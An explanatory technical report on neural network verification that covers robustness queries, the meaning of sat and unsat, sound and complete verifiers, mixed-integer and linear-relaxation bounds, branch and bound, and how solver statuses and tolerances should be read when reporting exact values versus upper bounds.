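# Exact values and sound upper bounds in neural network verification: how to report and read them

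## What a verifier is asked and what its answers mean

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove or disprove that a trained network has a stated property for every input in a given region. Unlike testing, which runs the network on a finite list of inputs, a verifier analyzes the whole region, which usually contains infinitely many inputs. It can therefore rule out failures on inputs that no test tried. Researchers have applied verifiers to image classifiers and to networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, among others.

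Much of the interest in neural network verification goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that a change to a test image too small for a person to see could switch an image classifier's prediction. The paper named the altered images adversarial examples, and the change itself is now usually called an adversarial perturbation. Random noise does not explain the effect, since someone has to search for the right change. This raises the question of whether such a change exists for a particular image and network.

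### The robustness query

A classifier takes a list of numbers x, such as the brightness of each pixel, computes a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. It computes these scores through layers of simple units. Most of the networks discussed here use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which adds up weighted values from the previous layer and replaces a negative total with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

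Take an image x whose correct class is c, and a distance ε. The allowed inputs x′ are those that differ from x by at most ε in every pixel and still have valid pixel values. (Other ways of measuring distance are possible, for instance the sum of all the changes.) The network is robust at x if the correct class keeps the highest score on every allowed x′. Writing f_j(x′) for the score of class j, the worst-case margin is

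m(x) = min [ f_c(x′) − f_j(x′) ], over every allowed x′ and every class j other than c.

The network is robust at x exactly when m(x) > 0. Li, Xie and Li (2020) pose the problem this way in *SoK*, a survey of the field, with a separate minimisation for each rival class. This reduces a question about infinitely many inputs to a question about the sign of one number, so the exact value isn't needed. A proof that the margin is at least 0.3 establishes robustness even if the true value is 0.8, but a proof that it is at least −0.2 leaves open whether the network is robust.

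Authors differ on whether a tie between the correct class and another class counts as a failure. Li and colleagues require a strictly positive margin, so a tie is a failure. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) count an input against the network only if another class scores strictly higher than the correct one. Two correct tools could therefore give opposite answers, but only when the worst case is an exact tie.

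Robustness is one of many properties a verifier can check. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form: for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds, where f(x) is the network's output. For example, an aircraft network should never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and closing. A query consists of a network, an input region and a property. Competitions add a time limit and call the result an instance.

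### Three outcomes, and the words "sat" and "unsat"

A query is verified if the tool proves the property, and violated if the tool finds a counterexample, which is an input in the region for which the property fails. Otherwise the query is unresolved, because the tool finished without an answer, ran out of time or memory, or crashed.

A toy network shows all three. It has one input x, which ranges from −1 to 1, two hidden units that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and an output that adds them, so the output is |x|.

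- Is the output always at most 0.9? No. The input x = 1 gives 1, and the query is violated.
- Is it always at most 2.5? Each hidden unit is at most 1, so the sum is at most 2. Verified.
- Is it always at most 1.5? Yes, since |x| never exceeds 1. But a verifier that bounds each hidden unit separately gets no further than 2. It has no proof, and it will never find a counterexample because there is none. For that verifier the query stays unresolved.

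The exact worst-case output here is 1. The number 2 is a sound upper bound, so it is guaranteed to be at least as large as the exact value but may not be close to it.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) ran their verifier on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One property was that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower. The tool proved this for 41 networks and timed out on the other 4, which is no evidence either way about those 4. A second property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice under similar conditions, failed on 35 networks. On review, this turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. So "violated" means that the property as written is false, which may or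 may not be a problem in practice.

Katz and colleagues reported these results as UNSAT, SAT and TIMEOUT, and newcomers often read the first two backwards. The terms come from satisfiability solvers, programs that look for values meeting a set of constraints and answer "sat" if such values exist and "unsat" if none do. A verifier uses this kind of search to check a claim about every input by looking for a counterexample. The claim "for every x, if P(x) then Q(f(x))" is false exactly when some x satisfies P(x) but not Q(f(x)), so the query describes such an x. "Unsat" therefore means that no counterexample exists and the property is verified, while "sat" means that one exists and the property is violated.

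The field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, works this way, according to its rules (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). For robustness, the query file specifies the permitted range of each pixel, and the verifier searches for an input in that range on which a wrong class wins. The files use a format called VNN-LIB. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives the format a formal semantics, which the first version lacked. One of the paper's sample queries restricts an input to between 0 and 1 and asserts that an output is at most 0.5. The assertion describes the violation to search for, not a requirement on the network, so "unsat" would mean that the output is above 0.5 on every permitted input.

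Cordeiro and colleagues point out that users have to do this negation by hand. This is easy to get wrong. A user who writes down the desired behaviour instead of its opposite will get "sat" if even one input produces that behaviour, and may mistake the answer for a counterexample or, worse, for a proof that the network always behaves as desired.

### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it never reports "verified" when the property is false. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, and Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, define the word this way. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound verifier's counterexamples to be genuine. The rest of this report uses the first definition, partly because anyone can expose a false counterexample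 by running the network on it, while a false "verified" is much harder to expose.

A false "verified" can go unnoticed. In VNN-COMP 2026, a correct answer of either kind earned 10 points, an unresolved instance earned 0, and a wrong answer lost 150, so guessing raised a tool's expected score only if the guess had more than about a 94% chance of being right. But the organisers generally do not know the true answer in advance, and when tools disagree, the one claiming a violation must produce a valid counterexample. A wrong "verified" therefore keeps its 10 points if no other tool refutes it. *SoundnessBench* (2024) makes the same point about testing verifiers in general, that if no tool can falsify a claim, there is no ready way to check the tool that made it. A verifier with a sound design can also have bugs in its code, and a proof about ideal arithmetic may not hold on a real computer.

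Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. The second property, completeness, is meant to exclude such programs, but its definition varies across the literature.

Tjeng and colleagues call a verifier complete if, given enough time, it answers every query with either a counterexample or a proof. This report uses the word in that sense, assuming the verifier also has enough memory and supports the query. Szász and colleagues require only that a complete verifier report every true property as true, and *FAME* (2026) uses the word in much the same way. An attack that searches for counterexamples and answers "true" whenever it finds none is complete under this second definition, as Szász and colleagues note, because a true property has no counterexample to find. The attack is also unsound, and Tjeng and colleagues would not call it complete because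 it never proves anything.

If a sound verifier runs to the end and reports every true property as true, any other final answer implies that the property is false. That answer may not come with a counterexample.

Liu and colleagues give both versions in one survey. In their introduction, the algorithm must recognise every property that holds; in their formal definition, it must never return "unknown", and every "violated" must be correct. They also describe methods that compute a set containing all the network's possible outputs and some impossible ones, then return "violated" if any part of that set breaks the property. On the toy network's third question, such a method would compare 2 with 1.5 and report a violation that does not exist. If an incomplete verifier returns "violated" without a counterexample, readers should treat the question as unresolved.

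Being complete is also a promise about unlimited time. It does not say that any given run will finish.

### Attacks, proofs and the direction of a bound

A failed attack does not prove that a network is robust. Tjeng and colleagues compared a standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), with their verifier, which could find the exact answer for some networks. PGD starts at a random allowed input and repeatedly shifts it in the direction that most harms the correct class, while keeping it inside the allowed region. They compared the two on adversarial error, the share of test inputs that the network misclassifies or that an allowed perturbation can make it misclassify.

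For one classifier of handwritten digits at ε = 0.4, on pixels running from 0 to 1, PGD gave an adversarial error of 39.22%, while the exact figure was 48.98%. PGD therefore missed an existing counterexample for nearly one test image in ten. The network misclassified 26.13% of the images without any perturbation. Excluding those, PGD missed about 43% of the images that a perturbation could flip. For a network of the same design at ε = 0.1, the gap was much smaller: PGD gave 4.11%, and the exact figure was 4.38%.

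PGD can miss counterexamples because it succeeds only if its starting point happens to lead downhill to one. Tjeng and colleagues found that its success rate drops sharply when the nearest counterexample lies close to the edge of the allowed region. They add that someone could deliberately train a network to have its counterexamples there, and it would look robust under attack. More restarts would help, but they would still sample only a finite number of points from an infinite set, so failing to find a counterexample would not prove that none exists.

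A successful attack proves a bound on the true value, but only from one side. Li and colleagues describe attacks and verification as approaching that value from two sides. Whether an attack gives the upper or the lower bound depends on the quantity being measured.

| Quantity | Counterexamples give | Proofs give |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case margin (a minimum) | an upper bound | a lower bound |
| Largest value of an output (a maximum) | a lower bound | an upper bound |
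| Adversarial error | a lower bound | an upper bound |
| Adversarial accuracy (100% minus the error) | an upper bound | a lower bound |
| Robustness radius (how far the input can move before a counterexample appears) | an upper bound | a lower bound |

The digit classifier illustrates the middle rows. PGD showed that its adversarial error was at least 39.22%. The best earlier proof method showed that the error was at most 62.49%, so its adversarial accuracy was at least 37.51%. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) takes its upper bounds on the radius from PGD and its lower bounds from proofs. A certificate of robustness out to distance r means that the true radius is at least r, and it may be much larger.

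The proof column always gives the pessimistic value, so the network may be better than the number reported there but never worse. From here on, "upper bound" means this pessimistic value for an error or a worst-case output, unless stated otherwise.

### Why exact answers are hard to get

Bounds are useful because exact answers can take too long to compute. The standard explanation, from Katz and colleagues, is that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear constraints on its inputs and outputs is NP-complete. Given such an input, a "yes" is quick to check, but unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

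The argument encodes 3-SAT, a well-known hard problem, as a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one of three true-or-false conditions to hold. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a ReLU can evaluate a clause as 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)), which is 1 if any of the three is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the values of the n clauses, and an input that meets the requirement that the total be n is a solution to the formula.

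The published proof was flawed, but its result holds. Network inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, and the construction meant to force them close to 0 or 1 also allows 0.5. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) identifies and repairs flaws in both halves of the proof, and shows that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

Their repair shows that the difficulty comes from the number of possible combinations of active ReLUs (which pass their input through) and inactive ReLUs (which output zero). Once the combination is known, the network is linear and the remaining problem is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰.

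Strictly, NP-completeness applies to finding a counterexample. Proving that none exists is the complementary problem, which *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) describes as coNP-complete. A violation therefore always has short evidence, the offending input, but nobody knows how to guarantee equally short evidence for a "verified" answer.

Approximating the true radius is also hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an answer within a factor of roughly ln n of the true radius for a network with n neurons, when distance is the sum of the pixel changes. A fast method can still guarantee a sound bound, but it cannot also guarantee that the bound is close to the true value for every network.

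These statements describe the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. Tjeng and colleagues tested a network with 107,496 ReLUs, and their complete verifier hit its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of the test images.

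## How exact values and upper bounds are computed

A network with two hidden units is enough to show how the main verification methods work and why their answers differ. It takes one input x between −1 and 1 and computes

h(x) = p − 2q, where p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(x − 0.5).

For negative x both units output zero, so h is 0. From 0 to 0.5 only p is active, and h(x) = x. Above 0.5 both are active, and h(x) = x − 2(x − 0.5) = 1 − x. So h rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls to 0 at x = 1, which makes its exact maximum 0.5. It always stays below 0.8 and 0.6, but not below 0.4.

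### Bounding the small network

Interval arithmetic is the method that requires the least computation. It calculates the lowest and highest value each unit could take, one unit at a time. Since x lies between −1 and 1, p lies between 0 and 1. Since x − 0.5 lies between −1.5 and 0.5, q lies between 0 and 0.5. The upper bound on p − 2q is then 1 − 0 = 1. This bound is sound but too high, because p reaches 1 only at x = 1, where q is 0.5. Interval arithmetic does not account for both units having the same input.

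A linear relaxation keeps that fact. It replaces each ReLU with straight-line limits on its output. The line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1) never falls below ReLU(x), so p ≤ (x + 1)/2. The other unit is at least 0 and at least x − 0.5. Together these give

h(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2·max(0, x − 0.5).

The right-hand side rises until x = 0.5 and falls afterwards, and its peak is 0.75.

Splitting the problem on the sign of x gives an even tighter bound. If x ≤ 0, both units output zero and h is 0. If x ≥ 0, then p equals x and needs no relaxation, so h(x) ≤ x − 2·max(0, x − 0.5), which is at most 0.5. The larger of the two results, 0.5, is an upper bound on h over the whole range.

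| Method | Result | Below 0.8? | Below 0.6? | Below 0.4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | h ≤ 1 | unresolved | unresolved | unresolved |
| Linear relaxation | h ≤ 0.75 | verified | unresolved | unresolved |
| Relaxation after the split | h ≤ 0.5 | verified | verified | unresolved |
| Exact method | maximum 0.5, at x = 0.5 | verified | verified | violated |

Two of the four methods give bounds too loose to prove that h stays below 0.6, even though it does. The same problem arose with the |x| network.

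The last two rows contain the same number but give different answers for the threshold 0.4, because only the exact method also supplies a counterexample, an input at which h reaches 0.5. A tool can often find a counterexample with little computation. Here the relaxed problem has its maximum at x = 0.5, and running the real network on that input gives h = 0.5 without any splitting.

### The mixed-integer encoding

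For larger networks, one exact method is to give the whole problem to a general-purpose optimiser. Tjeng and colleagues write the network as a mixed-integer linear program, in which a linear quantity is maximised or minimised subject to linear constraints, and some variables must be whole numbers.

Most of a ReLU network is linear already, so only the ReLUs need work. Consider a unit with input z and output y, and suppose the verifier has established that z lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0 the unit is always active and y = z. If u ≤ 0 it is always inactive and y = 0. Units of both kinds are stable. An unstable unit has l < 0 < u, and for each of these the encoding adds a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

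- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

With a = 0, the third constraint becomes y ≤ 0, so y must be 0. The second then requires z ≤ 0, and the fourth reduces to z ≥ l, which was already known. With a = 1, the fourth constraint becomes y ≤ z, so y must equal z. The first then requires z ≥ 0, and the third reduces to y ≤ u, which was also known. The encoding is exact because the two settings of a reproduce the two halves of the ReLU and allow no other values.

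h has two such variables, so there are four combinations. If both are off, x ≤ 0 and the maximum is 0. If p is on and q is off, x runs from 0 to 0.5 and the maximum is 0.5. If both are on, the maximum is also 0.5, at x = 0.5. If p is off and q is on, x would have to satisfy both x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.5, so the solver discards this combination.

The encoding is exact for any valid l and u, but the solving time depends heavily on how tight they are. Tjeng and colleagues tested this on a digit classifier at ε = 0.1. When they computed l and u for all possible images instead of only the allowed perturbations of the image being verified, the mean solving time rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds, and the mean number of cases the solver examined rose from about 2 to 650. Tight ranges help partly because they show more units to be stable, and a stable unit needs no variable a.

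### What happens when the switch can be fractional

The program is hard to solve because a must be 0 or 1. If a can be any number between 0 and 1, the result is an ordinary linear program, which is much easier to solve. The linear program still includes every real behaviour of the network, so its maximum is a sound upper bound, but it also includes behaviour that no real input produces.

Eliminating a from the last two constraints leaves a single upper limit:

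y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

This is the line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, it encloses a triangle, so the method is often called the triangle relaxation. For p, where l = −1 and u = 1, the line is (x + 1)/2, as above. At the relaxed maximum of h, the solver sets a = 0.75, as though the unit were three-quarters on. This gives p = 0.75 at x = 0.5, where the real unit outputs 0.5.

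No tighter set of linear constraints on z and y is possible for one unit considered alone. But combining the tightest description of each unit does not always give the tightest description of the network. For h, the true maximum is 0.5 and the relaxation gives 0.75.

The triangle is looser still when a unit has several inputs, as almost all do. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, give the example ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), with both inputs between 0 and 1. At x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle allows 0.25. The constraint y ≤ 0.5·x₂ holds for every permitted input and rules this out. The triangle misses this constraint because it depends only on the total z, not on the individual inputs. They also construct units for which the error grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Adding the missing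 constraints cut solving times on image classifiers by orders of magnitude.

### Linear bound propagation

Solving a linear program for every query is still slow on a large network and hard to do on a graphics processor (GPU). Linear bound propagation computes bounds without a solver. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced a version called CROWN, which gave its name to a family of later methods.

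The method starts from the output and works backwards. At each layer it has a linear expression in that layer's outputs which bounds the quantity of interest. It replaces every unit in the expression with a straight line in the unit's input. For an upper bound, a unit with a positive coefficient gets a line above its ReLU, and a unit with a negative coefficient gets a line below. The substitutions continue until only the network's inputs are left. If the expression is then A·x + c, and each input can move by ε from x₀, its largest value is

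A·x₀ + c + ε·(the sum of the absolute values of the entries of A).

This arithmetic is simple and runs well on GPUs. The ranges l and u needed for the lines come from running the same procedure with each hidden unit treated as an output.

The cost is that each unit gets only one line on each side. The triangle's lower side consists of two lines, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, and propagation must use a single line y ≥ αz with a slope α between 0 and 1. In h, this matters for q, which has a negative coefficient:

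h(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2α(x − 0.5) = (0.5 − 2α)x + 0.5 + α.

On [−1, 1], the largest value of this expression is 0.5 + α + |0.5 − 2α|. With α = 0 the bound is 1, no better than interval arithmetic, and with α = 1 it is 3. The best choice is α = 0.25, where x cancels and the bound is 0.75.

All of these bounds are sound. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) therefore adjust the slopes with gradient steps to tighten the bound, a method now called α-CROWN. If the adjustment stops early, the bound may be loose but is still sound. With the same l and u for every unit, the best slopes give exactly the linear program's bound, as they do here. The method can also give a tighter bound than the linear program, because it can adjust slopes to tighten l and u in the hidden layers, while the linear program takes those ranges as fixed.

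### Branch and bound

Splitting the problem can tighten a bound that is too loose, as it did with h. Branch and bound does this systematically. The verifier first bounds the whole query. If that bound does not settle the query, the verifier picks an unstable unit and creates two subproblems, one with the unit active and one with it inactive. It bounds each, drops any whose bound proves the property, and splits the rest again. The search ends when no subproblem is left, which proves the property, or when the verifier finds a counterexample.

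When the goal is to find a maximum rather than a yes or no answer, the highest upper bound among the subproblems is an upper bound on that maximum. The worst actual input found so far, called the incumbent, gives a lower bound. The difference between the two bounds is the gap, and the value is exact when the gap is zero. If the search stops early, the upper bound is still sound.

Mixed-integer solvers also work this way, using a linear program to bound each case, so the exact encoding and branch and bound are closely related. A specialised verifier can instead use a bound that takes much less computation.

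Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks because they have finitely many units to split. Once every unstable unit has a fixed state, a linear program needs no relaxation and gives the exact maximum on that branch, along with an input that reaches it. Ideally, most branches close long before that. For h, one split was enough out of a possible two.

Xu and colleagues point out that, for this argument to hold, a sound bounding method must also take account of the conditions that the splits impose. Earlier work had overlooked this requirement. Suppose a verifier splits h on both units and reaches the impossible case, p inactive and q active. A linear program shows that x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.5 have no solution, so the verifier can close the case. Plain propagation substitutes 0 for p and x − 0.5 for q, and gets h ≤ 1 − 2x. If x still ranges over [−1, 1], the bound is 3. No units are left to split,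 so the verifier can never close the case, even though it contains no inputs.

A tool could shrink the range of x in h, but it can't use this shortcut in a deep network, where a split restricts a complicated combination of inputs. Xu and colleagues solve a linear program only when needed to detect impossible cases. They report that their method runs about 30 times faster than a basic search that uses linear programs throughout.

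Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, include the split conditions in the propagation. For the impossible case, the verifier adds β₁·(−x) + β₂·(x − 0.5) to the bound, with both multipliers at least zero. The added terms cannot be negative where both conditions hold, so the bound remains valid there. Choosing β₂ = β₁ + 2 cancels x and leaves −β₁/2. Increasing β₁ can push this below any threshold, which closes the case. On a common set of image-classification queries, Wang and colleagues measured speedups of up to three orders of magnitude over searches based on linear programs.

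The order of the splits also affects the running time. A verifier could have split h on the sign of x − 0.5. This also gives a bound of 0.5, but only if the verifier then recalculates the range of x and draws a new line for p. With the old line, the split leaves the bound at 0.75 in both halves. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares candidate splits by their effects two levels further down before choosing one. It does this mainly near the top of the search, where a poor choice affects every branch below. In tests on two verifiers, the method solved up to 57% more instances.

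A verifier can split the input region instead of the units, as *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes. This suits networks with few inputs, such as the five-input ACAS Xu networks. Xu and colleagues note that it scales poorly to images, which have thousands of inputs.

### Smooth activations and attention

The completeness argument depends on units becoming linear after a split. A ReLU becomes linear after one split at zero. The sigmoid, tanh and GeLU functions are curved, so they remain nonlinear on each piece after a split. Attention, the main operation in transformer networks, has a similar problem because it multiplies computed quantities together.

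The simplest such product is a number times itself. On a range of width w, the straight line joining the ends of the curve x² lies above the curve by up to w²/4. Halving the range divides this error by four, but no number of halvings brings it to zero.

Interval arithmetic on h behaves in much the same way. On a piece of the input range from 0.5 to 0.5 + w, it gives the bound 0.5 + w. Pieces narrower than 0.1 are therefore enough to prove that h stays below 0.6, but no finite number of pieces proves that h is at most 0.5. For smooth networks, splitting can in principle prove any property that holds with a positive margin, provided the relaxation error shrinks towards zero as the pieces get smaller. A thin margin can still require an impractical number of splits, and if the worst case lies exactly on the threshold, the search may never end.

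*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended the search to these functions. Its method, GenBaB, can split a unit at points other than zero. Before verification starts, GenBaB looks for the split points that leave the least area between the upper and lower lines, and stores them in a table. On one network with sine activations, the share of instances verified rose from 4% to 60%. GenBaB still does not provide the guarantee that ReLU networks have.

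Nobody knows whether an algorithm can decide every exact verification query for a class of networks that includes those with sigmoid and tanh activations. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) proves that this question is equivalent to an open problem of the logician Alfred Tarski, which asks whether an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that combines ordinary arithmetic with the exponential function. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) still listed Tarski's problem as unsolved in April. *Iterated Narrow Networks* shows that a robust version of the verification problem, which gives up some precision, is NP-complete for all the common smooth activations, while the exact version is harder for several of them.

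So the word "complete" in a tool's description usually needs a qualification. For example, in the report on the 2025 competition, the developers of the verifier PyRAT claim completeness only for ReLU-based networks.

### Networks trained for a particular relaxation

How loose a relaxation is depends on the network as well as the method. The triangle for one unit has area |l|·u/2, and a stable unit has no triangle and no error. Training can exploit this by reducing an upper bound on the worst-case loss as well as the ordinary training loss. The bound is computed with the relaxation that the verifier will use later, so training favours weights for which that bound is tight.

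Tjeng and colleagues compared two digit classifiers with the same design and 4,804 ReLUs each. One was trained to minimise an upper bound from a linear relaxation, and the other was trained on adversarial examples found by PGD. At ε = 0.1, the first had an average of 121 unstable units per image and a mean verification time of 3.5 seconds. The second had 546 unstable units and took 136 seconds, a difference that network size does not explain.

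Whether a network was trained for the relaxation a verifier uses can matter more than whether the verifier is complete. One network in the same study was trained against a semidefinite relaxation, a kind that uses matrix constraints and takes more computation. An incomplete verifier based on that relaxation proved robustness for 372 images on which the complete verifier ran out of time. But on networks that weren't trained for verification, the best incomplete methods could certify less than half of the true safe distance.

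A weak bound may mean that the network is fragile, or that the network is robust but the chosen relaxation is too loose to prove it. Comparing two training methods by their certified results under one relaxation will favour whichever method trained against that relaxation.

Certified training also does not make every query easy. One benchmark for the 2026 competition took 60 queries from six such networks and deliberately included 18 that the leading verifier had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds. The best tool in the competition settled 38 of the 60.

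### What the leading tools do now

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) observed in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best tools seemed to be converging on linear bound propagation on GPUs inside a branch-and-bound search. Ladner and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2026.

α,β-CROWN won in both years. It combines the adjustable slopes, the split multipliers and GenBaB, and adds constraints called cutting planes to tighten its bounds. For smaller networks, it still uses the mixed-integer encoding. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, and it has its own GPU branch-and-bound solver. PyRAT came third with 2,679. It bounds networks with zonotopes, a type of many-sided region, and splits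 inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger ones.

Results on transformers were weaker. On 200 vision-transformer queries, α,β-CROWN verified 123 and Vibecheck 111. ACT reported all 200 as verified. No other tool produced a counterexample, but that does not confirm ACT's answers. On other benchmarks, the organisers penalised ACT for 10 incorrect or unsupported results.

The 2026 competition also included SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs a PGD attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits. Comparing its results with those of other tools shows how much the search adds. On the ACAS Xu benchmark, where 139 properties are true, SuperSimple proved 54 and each of the top three tools proved all 139. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121.

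## How time limits and solver settings turn exact methods into bounds

Tjeng and colleagues point out that, under a time limit, a complete verifier behaves like an incomplete one and settles only some queries. A search that runs out of time has still proved a bound, but the bound is useful only if the software reports it and the user reads it correctly.

### What a stopped search has proved

When a branch-and-bound search for a maximum stops, it gives a lower bound and a proved upper bound. The lower bound is the network's output at the incumbent, the best input found so far. The upper bound is the highest upper bound among the cases still open, or the incumbent's output if that is higher.

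The small network h has an exact maximum of 0.5. Suppose a solver has found that h is 0.25 at x = 0.25 and has computed the linear relaxation's upper bound of 0.75, but reaches its time limit before making a split. It should report that the maximum lies in [0.25, 0.75]. The property "h is always below 0.8" is then verified, and "h is always below 0.2" is violated, with x = 0.25 as the counterexample. Queries with thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 stay unresolved because both values fall inside the interval.

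More time can narrow the interval from both ends. Trying x = 0.5 raises the lower end to 0.5. Splitting on the sign of x lowers the upper end to 0.5, but only after the solver has bounded both halves. If it stops after the half with x ≤ 0, where h is 0, the other half still has the whole problem's bound of 0.75, so the upper bound on h remains 0.75. A program that ignored the unfinished half would report an upper bound that is too low.

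For a robustness margin, which is a minimum, the upper and lower bounds swap roles. In *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) recorded both bounds, the number of branches and the share already verified while three verifiers ran. A run ends as soon as either bound crosses zero, because the sign of the margin is then known. So even when a complete verifier returns "verified", it usually gives only a bound on the margin.

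When a run times out, the remaining bounds can show how close it came to an answer. VNN-COMP gives no credit for this.

### What each solver status allows one to claim

A general-purpose optimiser such as Gurobi, a commercial solver that many verifiers use, ends each run with a status. The meaning of that status depends on the problem the optimiser was given. Tjeng and colleagues use the optimiser to search for an allowed input on which a wrong class wins, while other tools use it to find the largest value of an output.

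| Status | Searching for a counterexample | Maximising an output |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | violated, if the real network fails on the input found | the maximum lies between the incumbent's output and the proved bound, which differ by at most the tolerance |
| Infeasible | verified | the encoding contains a mistake |
| Time limit | unresolved | the maximum lies between the incumbent's output and the proved bound |
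| Memory limit | unresolved | as for a time limit, if the solver returned its bounds before stopping |
| Numerical trouble | unresolved | a lower bound only, after running the network on the incumbent |

"Infeasible", like "unsat", means that no values satisfy all the constraints. An optimiser should never return it for a maximisation, because every allowed input has an output.

The status applies to the constraints the solver received, which may not match the network. Suppose a programmer encoding h enters 0.3 instead of 1 as the upper limit on the first unit's input, which removes every x above 0.3 from the problem. When the solver maximizes h, it returns 0.3 with the status "optimal". When it searches for an input where h is at least 0.4, it returns "infeasible", and the programmer records a false "verified".

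A solver can also report "optimal" when a small gap remains. By default, Gurobi stops when the relative gap, the distance between the two bounds divided by the size of the incumbent's value, is at most 0.01%. The open-source solver HiGHS uses the same relative default and also stops at an absolute gap of one millionth. The solver SCIP continues by default until the gap is zero. Users can change these settings, so a paper that reports exact values should state the tolerance.

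Gurobi could stop on h with an incumbent of 0.5 and a proved upper bound of 0.50005, and report 0.5 as the optimal value. Someone checking that h never exceeds 0.50003 would have to use the proved bound, which is slightly too high to show this.

A relative tolerance this small does no harm when only the sign of a margin matters. If the smallest margin found is positive, the proved lower bound is at least 99.99% of it and is also positive. An absolute tolerance gives no such protection. With HiGHS's default, the smallest margin found could be half a millionth while the proved lower bound is minus half a millionth, and the solver would still report "optimal". (All this assumes exact arithmetic. Real solvers also tolerate slightly broken constraints, which is a separate source of error.)

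### Mistaking the incumbent for an upper bound

A more serious mistake is to report the incumbent's output as a proved upper bound before the search has finished. Stuart and Duggirala's *Comparison of Two Approaches for Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes what appears to be this mistake in Dutta and colleagues' tool for computing the range of a network's outputs.

The tool uses gradient steps to climb to a local maximum u, then uses Gurobi to search for an allowed input with a higher value. If Gurobi finds one, the tool climbs again from there. If Gurobi proves that there is none, u is a sound upper bound, up to a small tolerance. But sometimes Gurobi did neither, and the code seemed to treat this as a proof. If a climb on h stopped at x = 0.25 and Gurobi did neither, the same rule would make 0.25 an upper bound on h, and the tool would wrongly verify that h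 stays below 0.4.

Stuart and Duggirala ran the tool on a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 20 units, using four images and four noise levels. Gurobi left two of the 16 queries undecided, but the tool reported both as verified. A sound method based on zonotopes also verified these two queries, which confirmed that both verdicts were right. That method verified 11 queries overall, compared with the tool's 9, and took under a second for each, while the search took around 8,000 seconds.

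The verdicts were right, so a test that compared only final answers would have missed the problem. Stuart and Duggirala found it by looking at how the code handled Gurobi's result. The fix is to treat an undecided run as its own outcome and to take the upper bound from the bound the solver has proved, which is stored separately from the incumbent's value.

### How much "exact" depends on the software

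Two verifiers can be exact in principle and still finish very different numbers of queries. Tjeng and colleagues showed this by removing one feature of their verifier at a time and running each version on the same digit classifier at ε = 0.1. Every version encodes the network exactly, so all of them would agree given unlimited time.

| Feature removed | Mean time to compute unit ranges (s) | Mean time for the final solve (s) | Images timed out |
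|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.44 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Progressive tightening | 7.66 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Restricted input domain | 1.49, plus 3,593 once for all images | 56.47 | 0.47% |
| Asymmetric bounds | 4,465.11 | 133.03 | 3.00% |

In progressive tightening, the verifier first computes each unit's range with interval arithmetic and uses slower linear programs only where a tighter range would help. Removing this step roughly doubled the total time but caused no timeouts. Without the restricted input domain, the verifier computes ranges for all possible images instead of only the allowed perturbations.

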